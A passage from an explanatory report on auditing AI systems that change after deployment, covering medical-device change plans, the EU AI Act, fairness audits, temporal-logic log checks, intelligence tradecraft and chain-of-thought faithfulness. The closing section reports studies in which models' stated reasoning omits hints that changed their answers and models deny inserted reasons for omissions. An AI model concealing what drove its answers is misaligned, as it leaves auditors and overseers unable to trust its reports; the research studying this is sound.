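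The FDA's slides illustrate the boundary with software that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a special drug. The plan allows the manufacturer to make detection faster as long as accuracy doesn't fall below a set level. A retrained version that processes images 20 per cent faster with equivalent accuracy needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug does, because the plan didn't cover dosing.

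If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell across state lines, and could seize it or seek an injunction. The FDA also requires that the device be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot win approval for an inadequate device by promising to improve it.

Plans are optional and still fairly uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 (17 per cent) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

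### One device that changed under its plan

Fibresolve is software that examines chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the software uses the first version instead.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets by detecting more than 30 per cent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clearing more than 80 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The plan also set a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points, so the data had to rule out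 a drop that large from the old version on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed because both intervals lie well above −10. Both intervals also include zero, so the study does not establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the published figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them.

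The study is not an independent validation, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. Staff of the manufacturer, IMVARIA, took part, and the study reused the patients from the trial that supported the original authorisation. If the company tests every future version on the same 300 people, it may gradually select versions that happen to suit those people.

A margin of 10 points is also generous when sensitivity starts at 41 per cent. If the company compared each new version only with the previous one, each could lose a few points and still pass. The 30 per cent target would eventually stop the decline, but comparing every new version with the one the FDA originally authorised would stop it sooner.

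### What European law counts as a new system

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it happens after the system has gone on the market or into use, the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

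Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A description such as "the system will learn from experience" would probably not be enough, because it doesn't specify anything about performance.

The exemption resembles an FDA plan, but it may not require a regulator's approval. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider of a hiring tool could therefore write its own plan for change and judge it adequate.

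None of this applies yet. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin, and postponed them. These duties, including the logging duties in Article 12, now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

The duties for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the fund's assistant, have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Kwon and Casper explain that under the Code, certain events trigger new evaluations of the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk". Measure 1.2 requires evaluations when training computation, computation per answer or the model's "affordances" (what it has the means to do) cross certain thresholds. Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its safety report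 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its earlier case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and an increase in computation per answer, so it covers some changes that leave the weights untouched.

The weakness is that the company decides which changes are material. Suppose it ignores any change that lowers a safety test score by less than 2 points, then makes ten changes that each lower it by 1.5 points. The score falls by 15 points without triggering a review. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it fully evaluated, the second change would trigger a review. Kwon and Casper raise the same concern about California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but let each company set its own criteria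 for which modifications it must disclose.

### Updates that preserve an audited property

A change control plan raises a statistical question: how much data does an auditor need to show that a result will survive a whole set of permitted updates? Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, work this out for statistical parity, which measures the difference between the rates at which two groups get a favourable decision:

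$$\mu(f) = \left| P(f(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 0) - P(f(x)=1 \mid \text{group } 1) \right|$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $f(x)=1$ means applicant $x$ gets a yes. An update is property-preserving if the new model's $\mu$ stays within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the old one's.

Suppose the fund's model backs 6 of 10 founders from elite universities and 4 of 10 others, a gap of 0.2. After an update, it backs 7 of 10 and 5 of 10. The gap is still 0.2, so the update preserves the property even though some founders get a different answer. But the formula uses the absolute difference, so the gap would also be 0.2 if the bias reversed and the new model backed 4 of 10 founders from elite universities and 6 of 10 others. An auditor who cares which group benefits should keep the sign. Preserving parity also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that chose founders by lottery could have the same gap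 as an accurate one.

Ajarra and Basu describe earlier work in which Yan and Zhang required the updated model to give the same answers as before on a chosen set of test cases. That set had to be large enough to reconstruct the model, so the owner could hardly change anything. Ajarra and Basu's approach lets individual answers change as long as the gap stays the same.

The auditor needs a random sample of the old model's decisions, the group each person belongs to, and the set of models that the owner might switch to, called the strategic class $\mathcal{F}$. They don't need to know how the old model works. From this information, the auditor estimates the old model's gap and looks for models in $\mathcal{F}$ with the same gap. "Weak" auditing requires the auditor to find one such model, while "strong" auditing requires them to identify all of them. Strong auditing is therefore closer to approving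 a range of changes in advance.

For weak auditing with a finite list of models, a sufficient sample size is roughly

$$m = \frac{18}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{8|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of models on the list and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. The size of the list matters because a random sample may misrepresent any model on it, and a longer list gives more opportunities for this. However, the chance that a sample misrepresents a given model falls exponentially as the sample grows, so the auditor needs only a little more data for each doubling of the list.

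With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 36,500 decisions for one permitted model, 69,700 for 100 models and 102,900 for 10,000. Halving the tolerance would quadruple all three figures. These worst-case figures are far higher than simple cases need. Measuring the gap of a single known model with a margin of error of 5 points would take about 1,500 decisions, if they were split evenly between the groups. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of decisions needed grows than for planning an audit.

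Many classes of model are infinite, because a weight can take any value. For these, Ajarra and Basu replace the length of the list with a measure called the SP dimension, which reflects how many different patterns of treatment across the two groups the permitted models can produce. The auditor needs more data for more flexible classes. If the permitted models could sort any number of people in every possible way, no finite sample would be enough. An owner who reserves the right to switch to any model therefore can't get a useful guarantee in advance, though the auditor can still test the new model in a separate audit once it exists.

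Ajarra and Basu tried the method on data about criminal defendants and about students. The original model was a simple model (logistic regression), and the permitted updates were small neural networks or random forests, which combine many decision trees. They sampled a limited number of models from each class, since nobody can test infinitely many. With 1,000 decisions, the estimation error was 0.023 for the defendants and 0.008 for the students. Both errors exceed the tolerance of 0.005 that Ajarra and Basu report meeting elsewhere in the paper, so the experiment gives only modest support for the method. They suggest using it to monitor language models but have not tested it on one.

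### Agents whose changes nobody can list

The fund's assistant writes its own notes, which can contain any text, so nobody can list its future states. Even if it could save only 100 standard notes, each either in its memory or not, it would have $2^{100}$ possible states, or about a million trillion trillion. The formula requires only about 536,000 decisions, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of states. But to find out which states preserve the gap, the auditor would have to run the assistant in each of them, which is impossible.

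An FDA-style plan would fail for the same reason, since the manufacturer couldn't specify each change. The fund could instead write a protocol for accepting changes it hasn't foreseen. The assistant would put each new note in a queue, and software would run a fixed set of test pitches with and without it. The note would enter the memory only if the results stayed within set limits. At 200 requests per note and 20 notes a day, this would take 4,000 requests a day, nearly a full run of Facchini's audit. The software would also have to compare the whole memory with an empty one periodically, because individually harmless notes may be harmful together.

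It is easier to limit what the assistant can do than what it can learn. The fund can list the tools the assistant may use, cap the computation per answer and require a partner's approval before the assistant sends any money. An auditor can check these limits without knowing what is in the notes. But they don't prevent the assistant from giving biased advice, so somebody still has to watch what it does. The FDA has said it may require a performance monitoring plan for devices that use generative AI.

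### Rules about behaviour over long periods

Some failures can't be seen in any single answer because each step looks normal and only the order is wrong. For example, an assistant might save a note on Monday and make an offer on Thursday without being tested in between. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith call rules about such sequences "temporally extended constraints" and automatically check a system's log against them (*Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, 2026).

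They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The fund's rule could be

$$\Box\,(\text{save} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{offer}\;\,\mathcal{U}\;\,\text{test}))$$

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", $\neg$ "not" and $\mathcal{U}$ "until". Whenever the assistant saves a note, it must not make an offer until someone has run a test.

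The method, called TRAC, divides the work between two programs. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step of the log and decides which of the events in the rule have occurred. A second program then rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be satisfied:

| Step in the log | What the rule now requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant saves a note | No offer until there is a test | Undecided |
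| A partner asks about a competitor | No offer until there is a test | Undecided |
| The assistant makes an offer | Nothing can satisfy it | Violated |

If someone had run a test at the third step, the program would have dropped that requirement and waited for the next note. The program also keeps the steps that led to the verdict, so a reviewer can check them.

A simpler approach would be to give a language model the log and ask whether the system broke any rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC on the logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and did science experiments in simulated worlds. TRAC with a small model as the labeller matched or beat much larger models judging alone. Telling the judges exactly which events occurred at each step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events. The answers treated as correct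 came from TRAC itself with perfect labels, so the comparison tests the labelling but not whether the rules were sensible.

In a separate test, the models had to say whether one event was eventually followed by another. Smaller models started making more mistakes when the events were about ten steps apart, and as the gap grew, their accuracy fell to little better than guessing. The strongest models could handle gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they too became less accurate when the rule was more complicated. The models were tested without tools, and newer models may do better.

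TRAC can also intervene. In another experiment, it simulated an agent's next three steps and acted if a violation looked likely, for example by reminding the agent of the rule or choosing the safest of five possible actions. For every combination of model and environment, at least one kind of intervention reduced violations, though no single kind worked best in all of them.

This approach suits systems that learn, because the rule stays the same however much the assistant's memory changes. But its verdicts are guaranteed only if the labels are right. A labeller that is correct at 99.9 per cent of steps will still make about ten mistakes in a log of 10,000 steps, and one of them may be to record an offer that never happened.

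Whether a log can show a violation also depends on how the rule is worded. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. No log can show a violation, since the company could still pay later. An auditor would need a deadline, such as 30 days. Other requirements don't fit this kind of logic at all, including fairness, which they leave to future work. If the assistant favours founders from elite universities, no single offer in the log breaks a rule, so the auditor has to compare rates across groups of founders.

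## How intelligence analysts retrace reasoning, and what AI does to it

An auditor can test a hiring tool for bias by comparing thousands of its decisions, but an intelligence analyst often has to defend a single judgement. Suppose a minister asks whether a neighbouring government will close a border crossing in the next twelve months, and the analyst puts the chance at about two in three. If the crossing stays open, the analyst may still have judged the evidence correctly, because events with that chance fail to happen about a third of the time. A reviewer has to retrace the analyst's reasoning to find out whether the judgement was sound.

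Colleagues and other agencies retrace an analyst's reasoning when they challenge a report before the minister sees it. The analyst retraces it again when new evidence arrives, to see which parts of the argument the evidence affects. Investigators do the same after a failure. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the American standards for analysis to one such failure, a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. After that failure, Congress passed a reform law in 2004.

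### What the American standards ask for

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), to give the directive its title, contains nine "tradecraft standards". Five of them do most to make a judgement retraceable:

- *Sources.* The analyst identifies the sources and methods behind a judgement and describes their quality, including possible bias or deception and the age of the information.
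- *Uncertainty.* The analyst states how likely the event is, how much confidence the evidence deserves, and what causes the uncertainty.
- *Assumptions.* The report keeps evidence separate from assumptions and judgements. If the argument depends on an assumption, the analyst says so and explains what would follow if it were wrong.
- *Alternatives.* The analyst assesses other plausible explanations or outcomes, and names signs that would make them more or less likely.
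- *Changes.* The analyst explains whether a major judgement differs from earlier published ones, and what new information or reasoning led to it.

For likelihood, analysts must use fixed terms with fixed ranges. ICD 203 offers two sets of terms, of which this is one:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
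| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The terms can exaggerate or hide a change in probability. A fall from 56 to 54 per cent changes the term, while a fall from 79 to 56 doesn't, so it helps to record the number as well.

Likelihood is also different from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but have little confidence that a border closure is "likely" if the claim depends on one informant. To avoid confusion, ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

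ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) adds rules for citations. Whenever a specific part of the analysis depends on a source, the analyst must add a numbered note that lets a reader find the document. The note should refer to the most original source that has the information in a usable form. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which describes the sources as a whole, including which matter most and which support or contradict one another.

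If a source could disappear, as a web page or a chat transcript might, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. If an intelligence report states how long it remains valid, the agency keeps the source information for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter.

### Three reports from two sources

On 1 July, the analyst asks an AI assistant to search the agency's files and answer the minister's question. The assistant finds three reports. The embassy has heard that customs officers have stopped issuing permits for the crossing. A partner country's intelligence service has heard the same. Satellite photographs show a pile of concrete barriers beside the road. The assistant concludes that a closure within twelve months is "likely".

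A simple calculation could lead to that answer. Suppose the chance of a closure was 20 per cent before any of the reports arrived, which means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each report was twice as likely to appear if the government was planning a closure as if it wasn't. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report then doubles the odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 2$$

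Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent, well within the range for "likely".

The analyst now follows the citations back and discovers that the embassy and the partner service both got their information from the same customs official. There are only two independent sources, so the odds are $\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 2 = 1$, or 50 per cent, and the judgement should have been "roughly even chance". (The partner service's report may still add a little, for instance if the service has its own reasons to trust the official.)

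The analyst found the mistake by looking for the most original source, as ICD 206 recommends. The assistant's list of citations would not have revealed it, since the two reports had different authors, numbers and dates. A source summary statement would have been the natural place to report the mistake.

### A different answer a month later

On 1 August, the analyst asks again about the same period. The provider has since updated the model, and the files contain a fourth report, which says the two governments have begun trade talks. The assistant now answers "roughly even chance".

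An answer of 50 per cent does not show that the new model allowed for the shared source. Suppose the report of trade talks was half as likely to appear if the government was planning a closure, so that it halves the odds. The assistant could have included the talks but counted the official twice, which gives $\frac{1}{4} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times \frac{1}{2} = 1$, or 50 per cent. It could also have reached 50 per cent by counting the official once and leaving out the talks. An analyst who avoided both mistakes would get odds of 1 to 2, or 33 per cent, and tell the minister that a closure was "unlikely".

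The answer could also have changed by chance. The passing of time has an effect too, though a small one here. At a constant daily risk, a month without a closure would lower the probability from 67 per cent to about 63. If the question had covered only 60 days, the first 30 days without a closure would have lowered it to 42 per cent, which counts as "unlikely".

To tell these explanations apart, the analyst needs records from both dates:

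| Record | What the analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Documents that the assistant received, with their original sources | Whether it had new evidence, and whether two reports share a source |
| Snapshot, system prompt, settings and saved memory | Whether the system had changed |
| Stated probability, assumptions and weight of each report | Which step of the stated argument changed |
| Several answers to the same question | How much the answer varies by chance |

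If the old snapshot is still available, the analyst can also run both models on both sets of documents. Suppose each combination gets 50 runs, and the assistant answers "likely" this often:

| | July documents | August documents |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 44 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| New model | 12 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

In these invented results, the update explains most of the change, and the trade talks made little difference to either model's answers. The analyst may well think the talks deserve more weight. Chance also plays a part, since two answers from the old model to the July documents would disagree around 21 per cent of the time about whether a closure was likely.

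If the provider has retired the old model, only the bottom row is available. It can show whether the trade talks affect the new model's answers, but not how the old model would have answered. The analyst can prepare for this by asking the question several times in July and saving every answer.

The table doesn't show why the new model is more cautious. To find out, the analyst can remove the partner service's report from the July documents and ask the model again. Its estimate should fall, perhaps from 67 to 50 per cent, if it had counted the report as independent evidence, and hardly change if it had allowed for the shared source. CREST's *AI and system developers* recommends building this kind of test into the software, so that a person who has been refused a loan, for example, could ask what would have happened with lower outgoings. The test measures what the system does, so it doesn't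 depend on the system's own account of its reasoning.

### Reconstructing an answer or justifying a conclusion

Retracing can serve two purposes. A reconstruction shows how the assistant reached its answer. A justification is a sound argument from the evidence to the conclusion, however the assistant got there. Suppose the assistant answered "likely" mainly because its training data contained many news stories about border closures, and the analyst then wrote a sound argument based on the permits and the barriers. The conclusion would be well justified, even though the assistant had barely used that evidence. A reconstruction can also be accurate when the argument is bad. For example, a complete log might show exactly how the assistant counted one official twice.

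In *Four principles of explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), NIST separates the principle that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs from the principle that its explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced them. A system can meet the first and fail the second, and researchers have found that the reasons a model states are not always the ones it used.

ICD 203 mainly requires analysts to justify their judgements. They must support each one with relevant information and coherent reasoning, and acknowledge significant evidence against it. They don't have to reconstruct every thought that led to a conclusion, which would be impossible because people have limited insight into their own thinking. A reviewer can hold analysts to the same standard whether or not they use AI, by asking for an argument and checking it.

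A good argument doesn't satisfy every part of the directive, however. Analysts must also describe the methods behind their judgements and explain what led to any change in them. When an analyst uses the assistant only to find documents, then reads them and draws a conclusion, a justification meets most of ICD 203's requirements. But if the analyst cites the assistant's 67 per cent as evidence, the assistant becomes part of the method, and the reader needs to know how reliable it is.

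Even in the simpler case, a reviewer can't tell from a justification what the assistant failed to find. If its search missed a report that the government had just renewed the crossing's staff contracts, the argument from the remaining reports might still look flawless. The reviewer would need the search terms and the list of documents to notice the omission.

Justifications can also hide a slant. When the evidence is mixed, an analyst can often write a respectable argument for either "likely" or "roughly even chance". If the assistant always chooses the more alarming answer, each report may pass review even though the reports together are misleading. An auditor could detect this by comparing many past judgements with what happened. Events that the assistant gave a 67 per cent chance should occur about two-thirds of the time. Each update to the assistant complicates the comparison, because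 the record then combines judgements from different systems.

### How people fill the gaps

An analyst who receives "likely" without an explanation may supply one, which is risky because a plausible story is easy to find. CREST warns that people fill such an "explanatory void" with their own beliefs, hunches and expectations. Even a simple graph can encourage them to see causes that the data don't support. An analyst who writes the justification after seeing the answer may therefore produce a neat argument that the assistant never made and the evidence only weakly supports.

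CREST's *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* (2021) defines explanation as the process by which people and AI systems establish and maintain common ground. They need to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. Its framework for better explanations divides relevance into three levels. A "cluster" is a group of features that tend to occur together, a "belief" is a reason they do, and a "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to action.

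In the border case, the cluster is the halt in permits and the barriers by the road. The assistant might believe that both occur because the government is preparing to close the crossing, and its policy might be to advise the minister to arrange another supply route. Separating the cluster, belief and policy helps the analyst locate a disagreement. For example, the analyst might accept the cluster but suspect that roadworks explain both features, which is the kind of alternative analysts should consider under ICD 203.

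CREST also recommends that explanations suit their audience, let people ask questions and, where necessary, help them act. In a later article, Chris Baber, who led the work for CREST, argues that an explanation should be a conversation about how different answers reflect different preferences and outcomes, rather than an account of how the system produced its answer.

This would probably help the minister, who cares more about the consequences of a closure than about the assistant's arithmetic. It is less useful to an auditor, because an assistant that adapts its explanation to each person could defend the same answer differently to two people, and nobody could compare the defences unless someone had saved both conversations. The analyst also wouldn't learn from such an explanation why the answer changed between July and August.

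Interviews with intelligence analysts suggest that they already keep some of the records needed to retrace their reasoning. For *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed seven analysts in British defence intelligence and excluded one whose role was very different. Each of the other six described a memorable task from start to finish, and later checked a diagram of how they had made their decisions. Four described keeping an audit trail from their conclusions to the source reports, four described colleagues challenging their hypotheses, and four considered how new findings affected earlier assessments. The remaining analysts may do the same things but not have mentioned them.

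The interviews covered analysts' ordinary work, not a trial of an AI tool, but Hepenstal and colleagues draw some warnings about such tools from them. If software extracted the names and places from every report, analysts might stop reading the reports and lose their sense of what is normal. An analyst who has read the embassy's reports for years might recognise the customs official from a turn of phrase, which someone who had seen only a database entry would miss. Hepenstal and colleagues also point out that if a tool provides only a result, the analyst can't tell which lines of inquiry it has explored and learns nothing that would help with the next task.

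### Scoring AI systems against the standards

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns the nine standards of ICD 203 into a checklist for AI systems. A system scores 0 to 3 on each standard. To score well on separating evidence from judgements, for instance, a program that summarises reports should state how many reports it used and link to them.

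Blasch and colleagues illustrated the scorecard with three existing tools, drawing on earlier user tests. ACT matches chat messages with objects in aerial video. Its scores add up to 17 out of 27, including a 0 for alternatives, which they considered acceptable for a tool that has to report in real time. WATCHMAN, which searches and combines many kinds of documents, got 25.

Blasch and colleagues describe the examples as notional, and some of the scores are hard to connect to the standards. WATCHMAN received full marks for alternatives because it provides its top 20 assessments, but a ranked list doesn't explain why the second assessment is weaker than the first. ACT got 2 points on the standard about changes in judgement because several case studies had shown similar results. That is evidence of consistency, but ICD 203 also calls for an explanation when a judgement changes, and a consistent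 tool could still be unable to give one.

McMahon, an American government analyst, wrote more detailed criteria for two of the standards, those on assumptions and alternatives. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights and went the wrong way along a one-way street. McMahon wants the assistant to be able to state those facts without adding that the suspect drove "evasively". It may then suggest that the suspect was trying to escape surveillance, if it cites a source on what escape attempts look like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the assistant must revise its conclusion. It must also explain why the evidence, assumptions or analysis made each alternative less persuasive.

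McMahon also requires "replicability", meaning that an analyst can follow the citations to the original documents and recreate the finding. This is closer to retracing than to replay. A separate criterion requires assumptions to stay consistent throughout a project unless new information arrives. A model update midway could violate that criterion without anyone in the agency noticing.

McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to meet these criteria. But the criteria were meant for an experiment, and McMahon reports no results, so they are best read as a specification for a future test.

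### What current policy adds

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that their staff can follow the analytic standards in ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff remain responsible for their analysis and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's recommendations. Agencies must also audit their systems periodically, list each model in a central registry and test for unexpected shifts in performance.

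Several of these rules would help the border analyst. The registry might show which model was in use in July, and the tests might detect that the new one was more cautious. The directive also requires agencies to keep data traceable from the AI's inputs to its outputs, but only "to the maximum extent practicable", so the trail may have gaps.

ICD 505 requires 30 days' notice of an expected change only if it could significantly harm another agency's operations or degrade an assigned intelligence function. An update that moved one judgement from "likely" to "roughly even chance" might not require notice. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, so the audit and registry rules might not cover an analyst who puts an unclassified question to a free chatbot.

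Retracing an AI system's reasoning is also harder when the system has learned from classified files. If the system could reveal material it has been given, ICD 505 by default classifies its output at the highest level of any of that material. A reviewer without clearance for that level couldn't read the answer, let alone retrace how the system reached it.

ODNI has also updated its citation rules. Federal News Network reports that a standard signed in December 2024 covers how analysts should cite public and commercial data, including material from generative AI. A sample citation from the software company Babel Street includes the name of the AI platform and the full prompt. Those details would not be enough to explain the August answer, because the platform and prompt were the same in July.

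### Whether the standards should change

ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology. McMahon argues that ODNI should add a paragraph on generative AI, instructing analysts to rely on their own independent judgement and to be able to explain the reasoning, evidence and confidence behind an assessment. McMahon worries that analysts may no longer be able to separate what they think from what the tool suggested. Some studies of office workers found that AI improved their performance, but others found that people relied on it too much and let it replace their own judgement.

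According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, the standards should also cover the data that analysts give to an AI tool, the prompts they use and their reasons for choosing a model, and developers should build the standards into the tools. The article also describes an opportunity, since AI can test competing explanations at a scale that used to take analysts too much time.

Prompt records would help show how the assistant influenced the analyst's thinking, which a finished report can't show. If the assistant begins by offering two explanations for the barriers, an analyst in a hurry may never think of a third, such as roadworks. The report might discuss both explanations carefully, but only the transcript would show that the assistant had chosen them.

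The case for leaving ICD 203 alone is that its principles don't depend on the technology. The directive already requires analysts to describe their methods, and McMahon accepts that the word "methodologies" is broad enough to include AI. Much of the proposed paragraph repeats duties that analysts already have. A rule requiring them to declare any use of AI would also be unreliable, because ordinary search tools now contain AI and, as McMahon notes, analysts may not know when they have used it. More paperwork is also a risk, because tradecraft can turn into a bureaucratic performance that no longer serves its purpose, as The Cipher Brief's article warns.

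On balance, the arguments support keeping the principles and improving the records. The clearest gap is in the standard on changes, which requires analysts to explain how new information or different reasoning led to a judgement. In the border case, the cause could instead be a software update or a random draw, and neither is a good reason to tell a minister something different. ODNI could require analysts to check whether the evidence, the argument or the system had changed, and to keep the snapshot name, the documents and several answers for as long as the judgement is in use. It could put those requirements in ICD 206 or in guidance under ICD 505, with only a small amendment to ICD 203.

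## Whether the reasoning a model states is the reasoning it used

Before the analyst's assistant answers that a border closure is "likely", it may write several pages about permits, barriers and trade talks. This text is called a chain of thought, and companies train "reasoning models" to produce it because it helps the models solve harder problems. The analyst could also ask the assistant to explain its answer afterwards. Both texts look like a record of how the assistant reached its conclusion, but the assistant writes the explanation only after it has answered.

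A model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, and what it writes becomes part of the input for its answer. If it writes that the embassy and the partner service both quoted the same customs official, its answer can draw on that sentence. The text can therefore be part of the computation, like the digits a person writes down during long division. But the model may not write down everything that affects its answer, or use everything it writes.

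An explanation requested after a model has answered is a reply to a new question and can't have influenced the answer. Some applications remove the chain of thought before sending the conversation back to the model, so it may have to explain reasoning it can no longer read. A reviewer can still check the explanation as an argument, which is mostly what the American analytic standards require for a human analyst's work. An auditor who wants to know what produced the answer would do better to start with the chain of thought and assess how faithful it is.

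### Planting a hint

Nobody has a readable record of everything that happens inside a model, so researchers can't compare its stated reasoning with the real thing. Instead, they add an influence of their own and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models in four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks B.
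2. The researcher asks the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, say D. The prompt might claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, or that the model itself chose D in an earlier conversation.
3. If the model switches to D, the researcher assumes that the hint caused the switch.
4. Another model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

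The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts and found that the cues swayed models whose stated reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in only 25 per cent of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought is not evidence that the model has stated the reasoning it used.

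The newer models Young tested did better on average. Their chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 switched answers, though the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate. Models acknowledged a hint about a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the professor's opinion and 36 per cent for their own supposed earlier answer.

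These figures depend heavily on how the chains of thought are judged. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the answer depended on the hint. A second method first searched for key phrases and accepted any chain of thought that contained one. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor's opinion at 97 per cent instead of 54. This moved the professor's opinion from among the influences that models are most likely to conceal to the one they most readily admit.

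DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the hosting service may have updated the model between the two studies.

The third step is also uncertain, because answers can vary even at temperature 0. One of Young's hints added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, yet 186 answers switched to it. If chance caused most of those switches, it could have caused a similar number for every other hint. That would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which produced only 650 switches in total. Some models may have been labelled unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had not affected their answers. Running each question many times with and without the hint would help to separate switches caused by the hint from those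 caused by chance.

Users who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that a hint influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 hint-influenced answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it acknowledged the hint in neither. An auditor who read only the answers would have found an acknowledgement in about a third of cases.

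*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes that a chain of thought is unfaithful whenever it omits a hint the model used. It argues that a model's computation is spread over many parallel operations, so any account of it in words has to leave things out and may be incomplete without being false. The paper also warns that developers could train models to mention hints without making them any better at reporting what drives their decisions. The first point is a fair objection to calling such models deceptive, but it doesn't help the venture capital fund much. If a founder's university raised the offer and the chain of thought discusses only the market for language-learning tools, the auditor has missed the bias whether the account is unfaithful or only incomplete.

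### Editing the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes too. If the border assistant still answers "likely" after a researcher deletes the last four of its five paragraphs of reasoning, its answer didn't depend on those paragraphs. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and found that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied a lot between tasks.

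In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited models' reasoning and then asked the models to explain their answers. They asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without interference, more than 99 per cent of the lists contained the expected item, which for the scientists was Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the chain of thought, as if the model had written it, saying that it should leave Einstein out. One version gave a mild reason, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The extreme version said that Einstein was human and that the model hated humans. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

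| Model | Still included the item (extreme / mild) | Admitted the inserted reason (extreme / mild) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

The text can clearly steer the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that every ordinary sentence in a chain of thought has an effect. The inserted sentence was a direct order, which is more forceful than most of what a model writes for itself.

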